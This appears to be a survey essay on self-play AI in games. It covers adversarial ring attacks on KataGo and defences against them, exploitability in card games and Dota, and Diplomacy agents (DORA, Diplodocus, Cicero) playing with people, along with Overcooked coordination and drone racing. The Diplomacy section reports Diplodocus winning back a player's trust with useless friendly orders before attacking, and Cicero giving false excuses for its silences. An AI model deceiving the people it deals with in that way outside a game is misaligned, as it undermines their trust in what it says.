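Q(a) is the average result the search has found so far after move a, and P(a) is the probability the network first gave to that move. N is the number of times the search has passed through this position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried move a from there, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rated as probable and the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a position the search hasn't visited before, the network evaluates it, and the search updates Q for every move that led there.

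A visit is one pass through the tree of possible moves that KataGo searches. KataGo plays the move its network suggests when it has one visit per move, but with 4,096 visits it examines thousands of continuations before choosing.

KataGo learns by playing against itself using search. Its network is trained to predict the moves the search preferred and the eventual winner. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. But the search depends on the network for guidance. If the network rates a dangerous position as safe and gives a low probability to the move that would rescue it, the search spends most of its visits on other moves. More visits help, because the exploration bonus for neglected moves grows with the square root of the total visits until the search tries them, but this can take a very long time.

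### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. It learned in much the same way as KataGo does, except that it played all its training games against KataGo and its search used KataGo's network to predict the other side's replies. In effect, the researchers were looking for a best response to the frozen KataGo. The adversary's network started out random and lost nearly every game, so they first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

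The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under KataGo's computer rules, stones left on the board still count even if they were certain to be captured. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass before removing them. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A player could fairly object that this has more to do with scoring conventions than with Go. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

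Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a weakness unrelated to the scoring rules. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they rate KataGo well above the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

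If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the players draw lots for colours, the value of Go is 0. KataGo's 97.3% loss rate gives it an average score of about −0.95, so its exploitability at that setting is at least 0.95. The maximum is 1, which is the exploitability of always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors.

KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary is a bad Go player, and amateurs beat it. Wang and colleagues had some reason not to expect this loop, because earlier researchers had argued that such loops become less common in games like Go as the players get stronger.

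### The ring

A player captures a group of connected stones, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point touching it. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

The adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then places stones around the outside of the ring, leaving it with fewer and fewer adjacent empty points. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, according to the researchers' website *Adversarial policies in Go*, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

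Wu's explanation starts from the rule of thumb that an eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail when the group forms a ring, because stones that look cut off at the eye are connected through the rest of the ring. Human beginners make the same mistake, but they generally stop once somebody explains it.

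People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a mid-level amateur who reported success with the same trick.

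Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and would ordinarily never beat either program. People who learned the technique did better, and have beaten both programs as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Defence by practice positions

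Wu responded in December 2022 by changing KataGo's training. About one self-play game in 1,250 started from a position where the attack was already under way, to teach the network how such games turn out. By May 2023, according to *Early adversarial training*, the new network beat the old adversary in 94% of games even without search. The researchers then resumed training the adversary, this time against the new network. The adversary shifted its ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

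In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) retested this defence after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but retraining that adversary raised its win rate to 92% and took 8% as much computing power as the defence.

More search still made KataGo harder to beat. One new ring attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536, the latter figure according to *Beyond the Board*. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The two networks faced different adversaries, so the May network wasn't necessarily weaker than the December one.

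Another attack, called "gift," doesn't use a ring. It relies on superko, a rule in most versions of Go against recreating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and needs to take one back, but superko forbids it. The adversary then revives a group that had been dead. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

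The December network was also harder for humans to beat. In March 2024, Pelrine beat it by hand when it used only one visit per move. The method requires more precision as the number of visits increases, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as difficult for people to learn.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, which exposed it to far more attacks than Wu's training had. With enough search, the final version rarely lost to any adversary from the earlier rounds.

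But at 65,536 visits, the program lost 42% of games to the adversary trained against it with 26% as much computing power. All the adversaries in the series built rings, which differed in size, position on the board and the shape of the group inside. Tseng and colleagues judged that a person would find them all about equally easy to defend against.

The adversary's 42% win rate alone does not show that KataGo is exploitable, because KataGo still won 58% of these games, for an average score of +0.16, above the value of the game. The losses are evidence of a serious flaw because the adversary's strategy is otherwise so weak. The adversary's 56% win rate against the May 2024 network gives a lower limit of 0.12 on exploitability, compared with 0.95 for the undefended program at far fewer visits.

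Someone attacking a finished program would not normally have its intermediate versions to practise on. To imitate this, Tseng and colleagues took a very early adversary and trained it directly against the final version. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training stopped helping. A second new adversary, which started from a later point, also failed at high visits. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds of training did protect KataGo against new adversaries, at least when it had time to search.

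In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. The attacker's 26% looks small because the defender's total includes all of KataGo's earlier training. Tseng and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by how little computing power it takes to stop any one attack, and suggest that a program trained against a large enough collection of attacks might become safe. That would require ways of finding attacks with much less computing power, or a program that learns more from each attack.

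### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the ring all used convolutional networks, or probably did. Each layer in such a network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes several layers to cross the board. Wu had suggested that the networks learned a local method of judging whether a group was safe, which then failed on large groups. A vision transformer, another type of network, can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not have this problem.

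Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch, using only games it played against itself. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but they estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, again by using a ring of stones.

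This makes it unlikely that convolution is the main cause. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs explored too little during self-play and so settled on a way of judging groups that works in their own games but fails on rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu agrees that rings seldom come up in self-play. KataGo learns a great deal about fights between ordinary groups, but too little of that knowledge carries over to rings.

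Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the program that went through nine rounds had seen many rings and still lost to new ones. Wu's explanation is that there are far too many kinds of ring. A ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside may be safe, doomed or undecided. A change in any of these, or in the number of empty points each group touches, can reverse the result. People can grasp the principle from a few examples, but the networks seem to need examples of most of the combinations. On this account, the weakness may have come from self-play, but it persists because the networks generalise poorly.

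A commenter suggested another explanation, that the attacks delay the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the search to find. Wu rejects this for the gift attack, which takes only two or three moves. Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions were the same whether or not the superko rule was in force. The same shape is harmless in most real games, so the network has probably learned to treat it as always harmless.

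The programs that lost all used neural networks and self-play, so the experiments so far don't show how much of their weakness comes from self-play and how much from neural networks in general. A better test would be to train a strong Go program in another way and attack that. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a growing population of varied opponents, or using the method behind DeepNash. If such a program could withstand newly trained adversaries, the case against ordinary self-play would be much stronger.

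### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo has continued to improve at ordinary Go. Its training site lists a larger and very strong network from April 2026, and the project has since released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports that the transformer networks misread complicated fights less often, but it doesn't test them against an opponent looking for mistakes.

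Nobody appears to have published a new adversary trained against any of these later networks, so we don't know how exploitable they are. The training site ranks networks by their games against other KataGo networks. It varies the opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but they all come from the same project, and none is designed to build rings. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. He expects KataGo to still misjudge some large ring with the right combination of features.

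A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but he started every game with two free stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values that head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns. After losing the first game, Shin won the second by 4.5 points with an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). So KataGo won back a good part of the lead even in the games it lost.

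Three years earlier, Pelrine had given a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and won. The bot was an older, unpatched version, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a much weaker player who knew about the ring could beat KataGo after giving it a head start, while the best player in the world needed a head start to win by playing good Go.

### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

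Smaller games make it easier to measure both strength and exploitability. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) measures both in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. The reigning champion, ByteRL, uses its network to play without searching. Rubin trained a network to imitate the runner-up and added a search that repeatedly guesses the opponent's hidden cards and picks the plan with the best average result across the guesses. Under competition time limits, this agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL. The same network won 26.8% without the search.

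Judged by that match, the two agents are almost equal. Rubin then froze each one and trained an attacker against it. The attacker's win rate settled at 90.1% against ByteRL. Against the searching agent, it reached 61.9% when the agent guessed 16 sets of hidden cards per decision and 69.3% when it guessed 64. On the scale used for Go, these win rates correspond to exploitability of at least about 0.80, 0.24 and 0.39.

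In the attack tests, the searching agent had the opponent's deck list, which it lacked in the 10,000-game match. With that information it won 59.6% of ordinary games against ByteRL, so the attacker faced a somewhat stronger agent than ByteRL. Rubin also trained only one attacker per setting, so the difference between 16 and 64 guesses could easily be due to chance. But a modest advantage in strength is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 90% to between 62% and 69%, and the results from Go also show a benefit from searching.

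How an agent is trained also affects how easily it can be exploited. Savcı trained attackers against policies for the Coin Game, a small two-player contest. The attackers' average score was −11.3 against policies that had been pulled towards a running average of themselves during training, and +7.8 against policies pulled towards a fixed reference. In another game, where strategies don't beat one another in a cycle, agents trained by plain self-play were the hardest to exploit, and attackers won only a quarter of their games against them. If KataGo's trouble is that it seldom meets rings of stones and generalises badly from the ones it does meet, there is no particular reason to expect that pulling it towards a running average would help.

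### OpenAI Five against the public

Skills learned in self-play can still work against people. OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It trained by playing itself, mostly against its current version and partly against older ones. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. As with Go, the system trained on the real game, although OpenAI limited the choice of characters and left out some features.

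Later that month, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. By the company's count, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams.

Since 29 teams shared the 42 wins, 13 were repeat wins by teams that had already beaten the AI. Luck is a poor explanation for the repeat wins because participating teams played just over two games each on average, and if every game had offered the same 0.6% chance of an upset, hardly any team would have won twice. The repeat winners may have been exceptionally good, or they may have found a weakness and used it again, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

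OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate is an average over the people who played it. Most of them had little time in four days to study an unfamiliar opponent, and they had no copy to practise against at home. KataGo's adversary could play against a frozen copy for as long as the researchers were willing to pay for computing. If somebody had trained an adversary against OpenAI Five in the same way, it might have found a Dota equivalent of the ring that beat KataGo, and there would have been little sign of it in the public games.

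## Diplomacy programs that play well among copies of themselves but not among people

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players each command a great power. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. Each player starts with three or four centres, and anyone who controls 18 wins outright.

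On each turn, the players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit. An attacker needs one supporting unit to dislodge a lone defender. The support may come from another player's unit, so anyone who wants to grow needs allies. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but nothing obliges them to keep their promises. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their orders.

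Many games end in a draw. A common scoring system then divides one point among the players in proportion to the squares of their supply-centre counts. For example, survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres get about 66%, 23% and 11% of the point. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

A computer can simulate Diplomacy's rules exactly, as it can with Go, but the rules don't determine how other players will try to cooperate.

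### Why there are several equilibria

Suppose France and Germany each have a unit next to a province that one enemy unit defends, and both would benefit from driving that unit out. They succeed if one attacks and the other supports, whichever country takes which role. They fail if both attack or both support. Both of the successful arrangements are equilibria.

Nothing in the rules favours having France attack over having Germany attack, so more computing power won't help a program predict which one a stranger will use. A program whose training partners always let France attack will fail every time with partners who expect Germany to attack. A real game contains many choices like this, including which neighbour to attack first and which orders count as a friendly signal. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a single turn, so a great many conventions are possible.

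Self-play's guarantee covers only two players, so it does not help here, even though the seven scores always add up to one.

### DORA in two-player and seven-player games

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play, with no human games. On each turn, one network proposes plausible sets of orders for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. A no-regret procedure then finds an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders. DORA chooses its orders from that equilibrium, and both networks train on the result. Because the first network may never propose a good but unusual set of orders, DORA also tries small local changes to its best candidates and keeps those that do better.

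The researchers first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria, on the same map. DORA played five of the top players on the website webDiplomacy, including the one ranked first, who could practise against it as much as they liked. It scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of games against it, so it still had weaknesses like those found in KataGo.

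Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program in a seven-player game of Diplomacy with six copies of another. DipNet is a network that imitates recorded human games, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on such games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
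| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

A single DORA scored above the 14.3% baseline against six DipNets, so it had clearly learned a good deal about the game. But a single SearchBot scored more than twice as high against the same opponents, and DORA scored below the baseline against six SearchBots. A single SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored almost nothing.

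The two training runs are the best evidence that conventions matter here as well as skill. Both used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. Each did badly when it was the only outsider, but if skill alone had decided these games, at least one should have scored 14.3% or more. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria.

Other versions started self-play from networks trained on human games. The best one kept using the human-trained network to propose orders during training. Playing against six SearchBots, it scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates but 28.4% after 300,000. A version that also let self-play change the proposals scored only 18.6% after 300,000. So starting from human games helps a lot, but further self-play can gradually undo the benefit.

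### A penalty for departing from human play

The remedy is to keep the program's play close to human play throughout training. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built Diplodocus this way, extending an earlier method called piKL.

The first step is to train a network on human games to predict what a person would do in each position. Call this human model τ. The program then chooses the policy π that maximises

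J(π, σ) − λ D(π ‖ τ),

where J is the expected score against the other players' policies σ, and D measures how far π departs from human play:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows quickly when the program favours actions that people rarely choose. λ sets how heavily the program is penalised for departing from human play.

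If the other players' policies are fixed for the moment and Q(a) is the expected score after action a, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ).

The program starts with the human probability of each action and raises it for actions with better expected scores. Suppose people in some position attack 90% of the time and retreat 10%, but retreating has an expected score 0.1 higher. The program retreats 11% of the time when λ is 1, 23% of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01.

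When λ is zero, there is no penalty and the program only maximises its score. If every simulated player does the same, the result is ordinary self-play, the method that produced DORA. When λ is very large, the program copies the human model and ignores the score. People can easily understand its play, but it is weak, because networks that imitate people at Diplomacy tend to play worse than the people they imitate.

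The other players' policies can change too, so Diplodocus works out everyone's policy together. It considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. Every simulated player draws a value of λ at random and chooses orders by a version of the formula above, given what the others have chosen so far. After many repetitions, Diplodocus has a forecast of each player's orders. The random values of λ allow for some people playing more conventionally than others. In self-play, the same procedure trains the networks to estimate the value of positions when the players are strong but still recognisably human.

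Diplodocus draws the simulated players' values of λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to pick whatever scores best against those players, even if a person would not play that way. On the first turn it uses a larger value so that its openings look more like human ones.

As an alternative, Bakhtin and colleagues built BRBot, which they trained as a best response to the human model by setting λ to zero for BRBot and nearly infinite for everyone else. Like the system that always plays paper in rock-paper-scissors, BRBot can come to depend on mistakes that the simulated players make but real people don't. In a mixed group of programs, it scored 18%, compared with 28% and 29% for two versions of Diplodocus.

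### Diplodocus among people

The researchers then ran a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and each of four programs played 50 games. All players were anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour to reduce the temptation to collude.

The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%. In a rating that also accounted for the strength of the opposition, the Diplodocus versions ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. DORA's method had beaten top players at the two-player game, but here it did slightly worse than average.

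The standard errors were 3 to 4 points. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is almost three times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. All three thought DORA was weak and bad at working with others. One noticed that when DORA played Turkey, it repeatedly acted as though Russia would not attack, and it seemed not to account for people holding grudges. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but they disagreed about which. One called the version trained to stick less closely to human play "exceptional", while another called it "very weak".

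Diplodocus played unconventionally even though it stayed close to a human model. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy research, describes its habits in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). As Germany, which people normally play with armies, it built mostly fleets and left its border with France weak. This worked because most French players did not see a Germany full of fleets as a threat, so they did not attack. In another game, it moved into Zijlstra's territory, won back his trust with a series of friendly but tactically useless orders, and then launched a crippling attack on him.

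A strategy that relies on France staying away is only safe until people playing France learn about it. Studying particular opponents is a normal part of Diplomacy, but the tournament hardly tested this risk because anonymity meant that people could not recognise the program from one game to the next. One reviewer thought that what made Diplodocus change allies was fairly predictable and "potentially exploitable". Another noticed that the version held closer to human play often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had turned it down.

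### Cicero and the full game

Negotiation makes the problem of conventions much harder, because programs that learn to communicate only with each other have no reason to use English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero, which plays the full game, including negotiation. They had records of more than 125,000 online games. About 40,000 of these included conversations, with almost 13 million messages in total.

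Cicero's planner predicts what each player will do using the same kind of penalty, but its model of human play also uses the conversation so far. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, the model assigns a higher probability to a withdrawal. The prediction also depends on what England would gain, so a promise raises that probability less if England would profit from breaking it. Cicero then chooses its own orders, along with orders for its negotiating partner that would suit Cicero and that the partner could plausibly accept. A language model turns this plan into a message, and several filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

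Cicero played 40 games between August and October 2022 in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The league's players did not know that a program was taking part, and none of their in-game messages suggested that they had noticed.

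This is strong evidence that a program can work with people who have no special knowledge of it, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against people trying to work out its weaknesses. If Cicero was the only program in each game, the 82 opponents met it about three times each on average, and they couldn't see who they were playing. Bakhtin and colleagues also note that Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans, and that the short negotiations may have helped hide such mistakes. Cicero considered how a message would affect the current turn, but not its effect on a relationship over the rest of the game.

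Zijlstra reports in *AI Finds A Way* that when Cicero planned to do something another player would dislike, its filters often rejected every honest message about it, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time, presumably because people in the training data often say this after a silence. Players tended to accept the excuse, but it worked less well when Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person. Regular opponents who knew about this habit could treat Cicero's silence as a warning.

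Newer language models can play the full game without any of this machinery. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes the board in text in a way that lets ordinary models finish games with no special training. Even a model with 24 billion parameters could do so, though larger models did best. Such models already write English and were trained on a lot of text about how people bargain, so they don't face DORA's problem in full. But comparing models with one another can't show how well they would do among people.

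*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the tactics in a large set of human games, and found that language models negotiate differently from people. Fine-tuning brought them closer to human style, which resembles raising λ. But a more human style will not necessarily win more games.

### When both players want the same thing

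Diplomacy mixes cooperation with betrayal, so it can be hard to tell which caused a bad result. In the cooking game Overcooked, two players share one score, so neither has a reason to make the other fail.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to explain why shared goals can make self-play less reliable. In the competitive one, the program chooses a move that earns 3 points against the opponent's best reply and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it chooses a move that earns 8 points if the partner replies perfectly, but they both get 1 if the partner makes a mistake. A program that plans for a perfect opponent in a two-player contest can only gain from the opponent's errors, but one that plans for a perfect partner may lose badly when the partner errs.

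Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They trained some agents by self-play, some in populations that played among themselves, and some with a network that imitated people. They built this network from part of a set of recordings of people playing together, about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They tested the agents with a second imitation network, built from the rest of the recordings, and then with 60 people recruited online.

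The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the imitation network. With real people, the agents trained on the human model scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. The researchers suspect it shrank because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the imitation network could not do.

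In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. If a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually moved in only one direction for a given part of the job, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. A helpful person can eventually adapt to these habits, but a rival in Diplomacy might exploit them.

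*PopGen* (2026) uses artificial partners to show how narrow a self-play agent's skills can be. The self-play cook had learned to handle dishes and soup. When its partner did that job and left the onions to it, it put none in the pot. An agent trained with a varied population of partners switched jobs and added about five onions per game.

### Doing without human data

Carroll and colleagues thought agents trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, and might then need less human data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first trained several agents by self-play across a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. These agents developed different conventions, and the researchers also kept less skilled versions from earlier in training.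 They then trained a new agent to cook with all of these partners in all of these kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner.

Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. It earned the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. People also rated it the most adaptable. Its internal state encoded its partner's skill, and its behaviour changed accordingly. It put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to help finish the other pot when playing with a well-trained artificial partner, but concentrated on completing a single soup when the partner was poorly trained.

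This weakens the case that a program must learn from human games before it can work with people. Training with varied partners can be enough, at least in a small kitchen with few sensible conventions, most of which self-play can discover. The comparison did not include an agent trained on human recordings, so it doesn't show which approach is better. Zhang and colleagues say their agent is limited by the variety of partners and kitchens it trains with. In Diplomacy, two runs of the same program arrived at conventions that failed against each other, and random variety would have to cover a far larger range than in the kitchen to include human conventions.

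Some of the gap also remains in Overcooked. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) paired 40 people with agents trained by another method that uses varied artificial partners. The agents coordinated well with people, but teams of a person and an agent still generally scored lower than teams of two agents. The researchers attributed this to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

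## Racing drones and fighter aircraft flown against opponents

A program that plays Go or Diplomacy can train on the exact rules, so its failures have to come from the other players. Aircraft are harder because a simulator can be wrong about the air and the motors as well as the opposing pilot. Experiments with small racing drones show in detail how the two kinds of error combine. The United States has also flown AI-controlled fighter jets against human pilots but has kept the scores secret.

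### Two drones that learn by racing each other

In drone racing, small four-rotor aircraft fly a course marked by gates. AI-controlled drones have rivalled champion human pilots, but most learned to fly the course alone, as fast as possible. Such training leaves out skills such as overtaking, blocking and judging when a risk is worth taking.

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones together in simulation, each with its own network. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It lost 2 points for a crash that ended its race and received a small penalty for violent turns. It received no reward for speed, overtaking or blocking.

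The drone that is behind still earns points, so the race is not zero-sum and the guarantee for self-play does not apply. In practice, both drones learned to race well, and the lead switched between them. The researchers kept the drone that had earned more points in training and discarded the other.

The researchers took few detailed measurements of the real drones and relied on domain randomisation instead. The real drones weighed 32 grams each and flew in a hall with 25 motion-capture cameras, which supplied each drone with its own position and its rival's. The drones therefore didn't have to spot their rivals themselves.

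One track was a figure of eight, 5 metres by 5, with five gates. The other was 8 metres by 7, with six gates and a split-S, a manoeuvre in which the drone rolls upside down and dives back the way it came. Each track also had a version with obstacles that forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it.

The researchers compared their racing policy with three others:

| Policy | Trained with a rival? | Main reward |
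|---|---|---|
| Racing | Yes | Passing gates and finishing laps, with more for being ahead |
| Solo gates | No | The same, but with nobody to beat |
| Progress | No | Getting closer to the next gate |
| Progress and overtaking | Yes | Getting closer to the next gate and gaining on the rival |

The progress reward is the usual one in this field. At each step, it equals the drone's previous distance to the next gate minus its current distance, so moving from 3 metres away to 2.9 earns 0.1. If the drone has to back off by half a metre to get round an obstacle, it loses 0.5 before it gains anything, which discourages it from finding the way round. Flying alone in simulation, the progress policy completed 100% of its runs on the figure of eight and 98% on the larger track, but none on either track with obstacles. The solo gates policy took 11% to 13% longer per lap on the clear tracks. With obstacles,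 it completed 98% of runs on the figure of eight and none on the larger track.

### Races in simulation and in the air

Each pair of policies flew 50 simulated races on each track. The racing policy won 91% of its races on average. Against the progress policy, it won all 50 races on the clear figure of eight and 42 on the clear larger track. It won fewer races on the figure of eight against the solo gates policy (62%) and the overtaking policy (66%). Pasumarti and colleagues say it often lost these races because its rival flew into it or behaved erratically in ways the racing policy had not met in training.

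The researchers then put the policies on real drones without retraining. On the figure of eight, the racing policy's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, and the progress policy's differed by 0.76. The researchers report that the racing policy's gap was 44.7% smaller, although the rounded figures imply about 43%. The racing policy also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the real figure of eight with obstacles. Neither policy had crashed in simulation in this comparison.

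The real head-to-head results rest on much less data, with only three races per pair. On the larger track, the racing policy won two races against the progress policy and drew the third because both drones crashed. On the figure of eight, it beat the progress policy directly, but the two had the same average win rate against all opponents.

The racing policy finished level because all three of its races against the overtaking policy were draws. The overtaking policy had transferred badly to the real drone, flew worst of the four, and could not win. But the racing policy crashed twice when it had a clear lead, and in the other race both drones crashed as they rushed for the central gate at the start.

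The overtaking policy used the same network in the simulator and in the hall, but the real drone responded differently to the network's commands. As a result, it flew in a way that the racing policy had never encountered. Even an engineer who models their own aircraft perfectly could run into this problem if they don't also model the rival's aircraft well.

The Go adversary also beat a much stronger player with strange moves, but researchers had trained it to find such moves. The overtaking policy accidentally caused its rival to crash.

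### Why racing may have helped

Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the training rival acted as a form of domain randomisation aimed at the policy's weak points. A rival that cuts in or blocks the racing line pushes a drone into awkward positions, and a drone that has learned to recover from those may also recover when the real air or motors push it off course. Pinto and colleagues had a similar idea when they trained simulated robots against an adversary that applied forces. The explanation is plausible, but Pasumarti and colleagues left testing it to future work.

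Their speed comparison cannot show whether training against a rival affected transfer, because the racing and progress policies also had different rewards. A policy rewarded for getting closer to the gate may learn to fly at the limits of the simulated motors, and this alone could make it transfer badly. The solo gates policy would be the right comparison, since it has the racing policy's reward and no rival, but the researchers report the speed gap only for the racing and progress policies.

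The evidence that competition improves performance within the simulator is stronger. The racing policy beat the solo gates policy on every track, most clearly on those with obstacles. It also adjusted to its rival. On the larger track, its average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second after the rival crashed, when the bonuses for being ahead were safe and there was less reason to take risks. In one real race, the leading drone swung wide as it entered a gate and forced the one behind into the frame.

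No human flew in any of these races, and every network stopped learning before it raced its opponents. The racing policy did fairly well against opponents it had not trained with, but none of them was learning how to beat it. The researchers list quickly adapting opponents as a subject for future work.

### A robot that plays Klask

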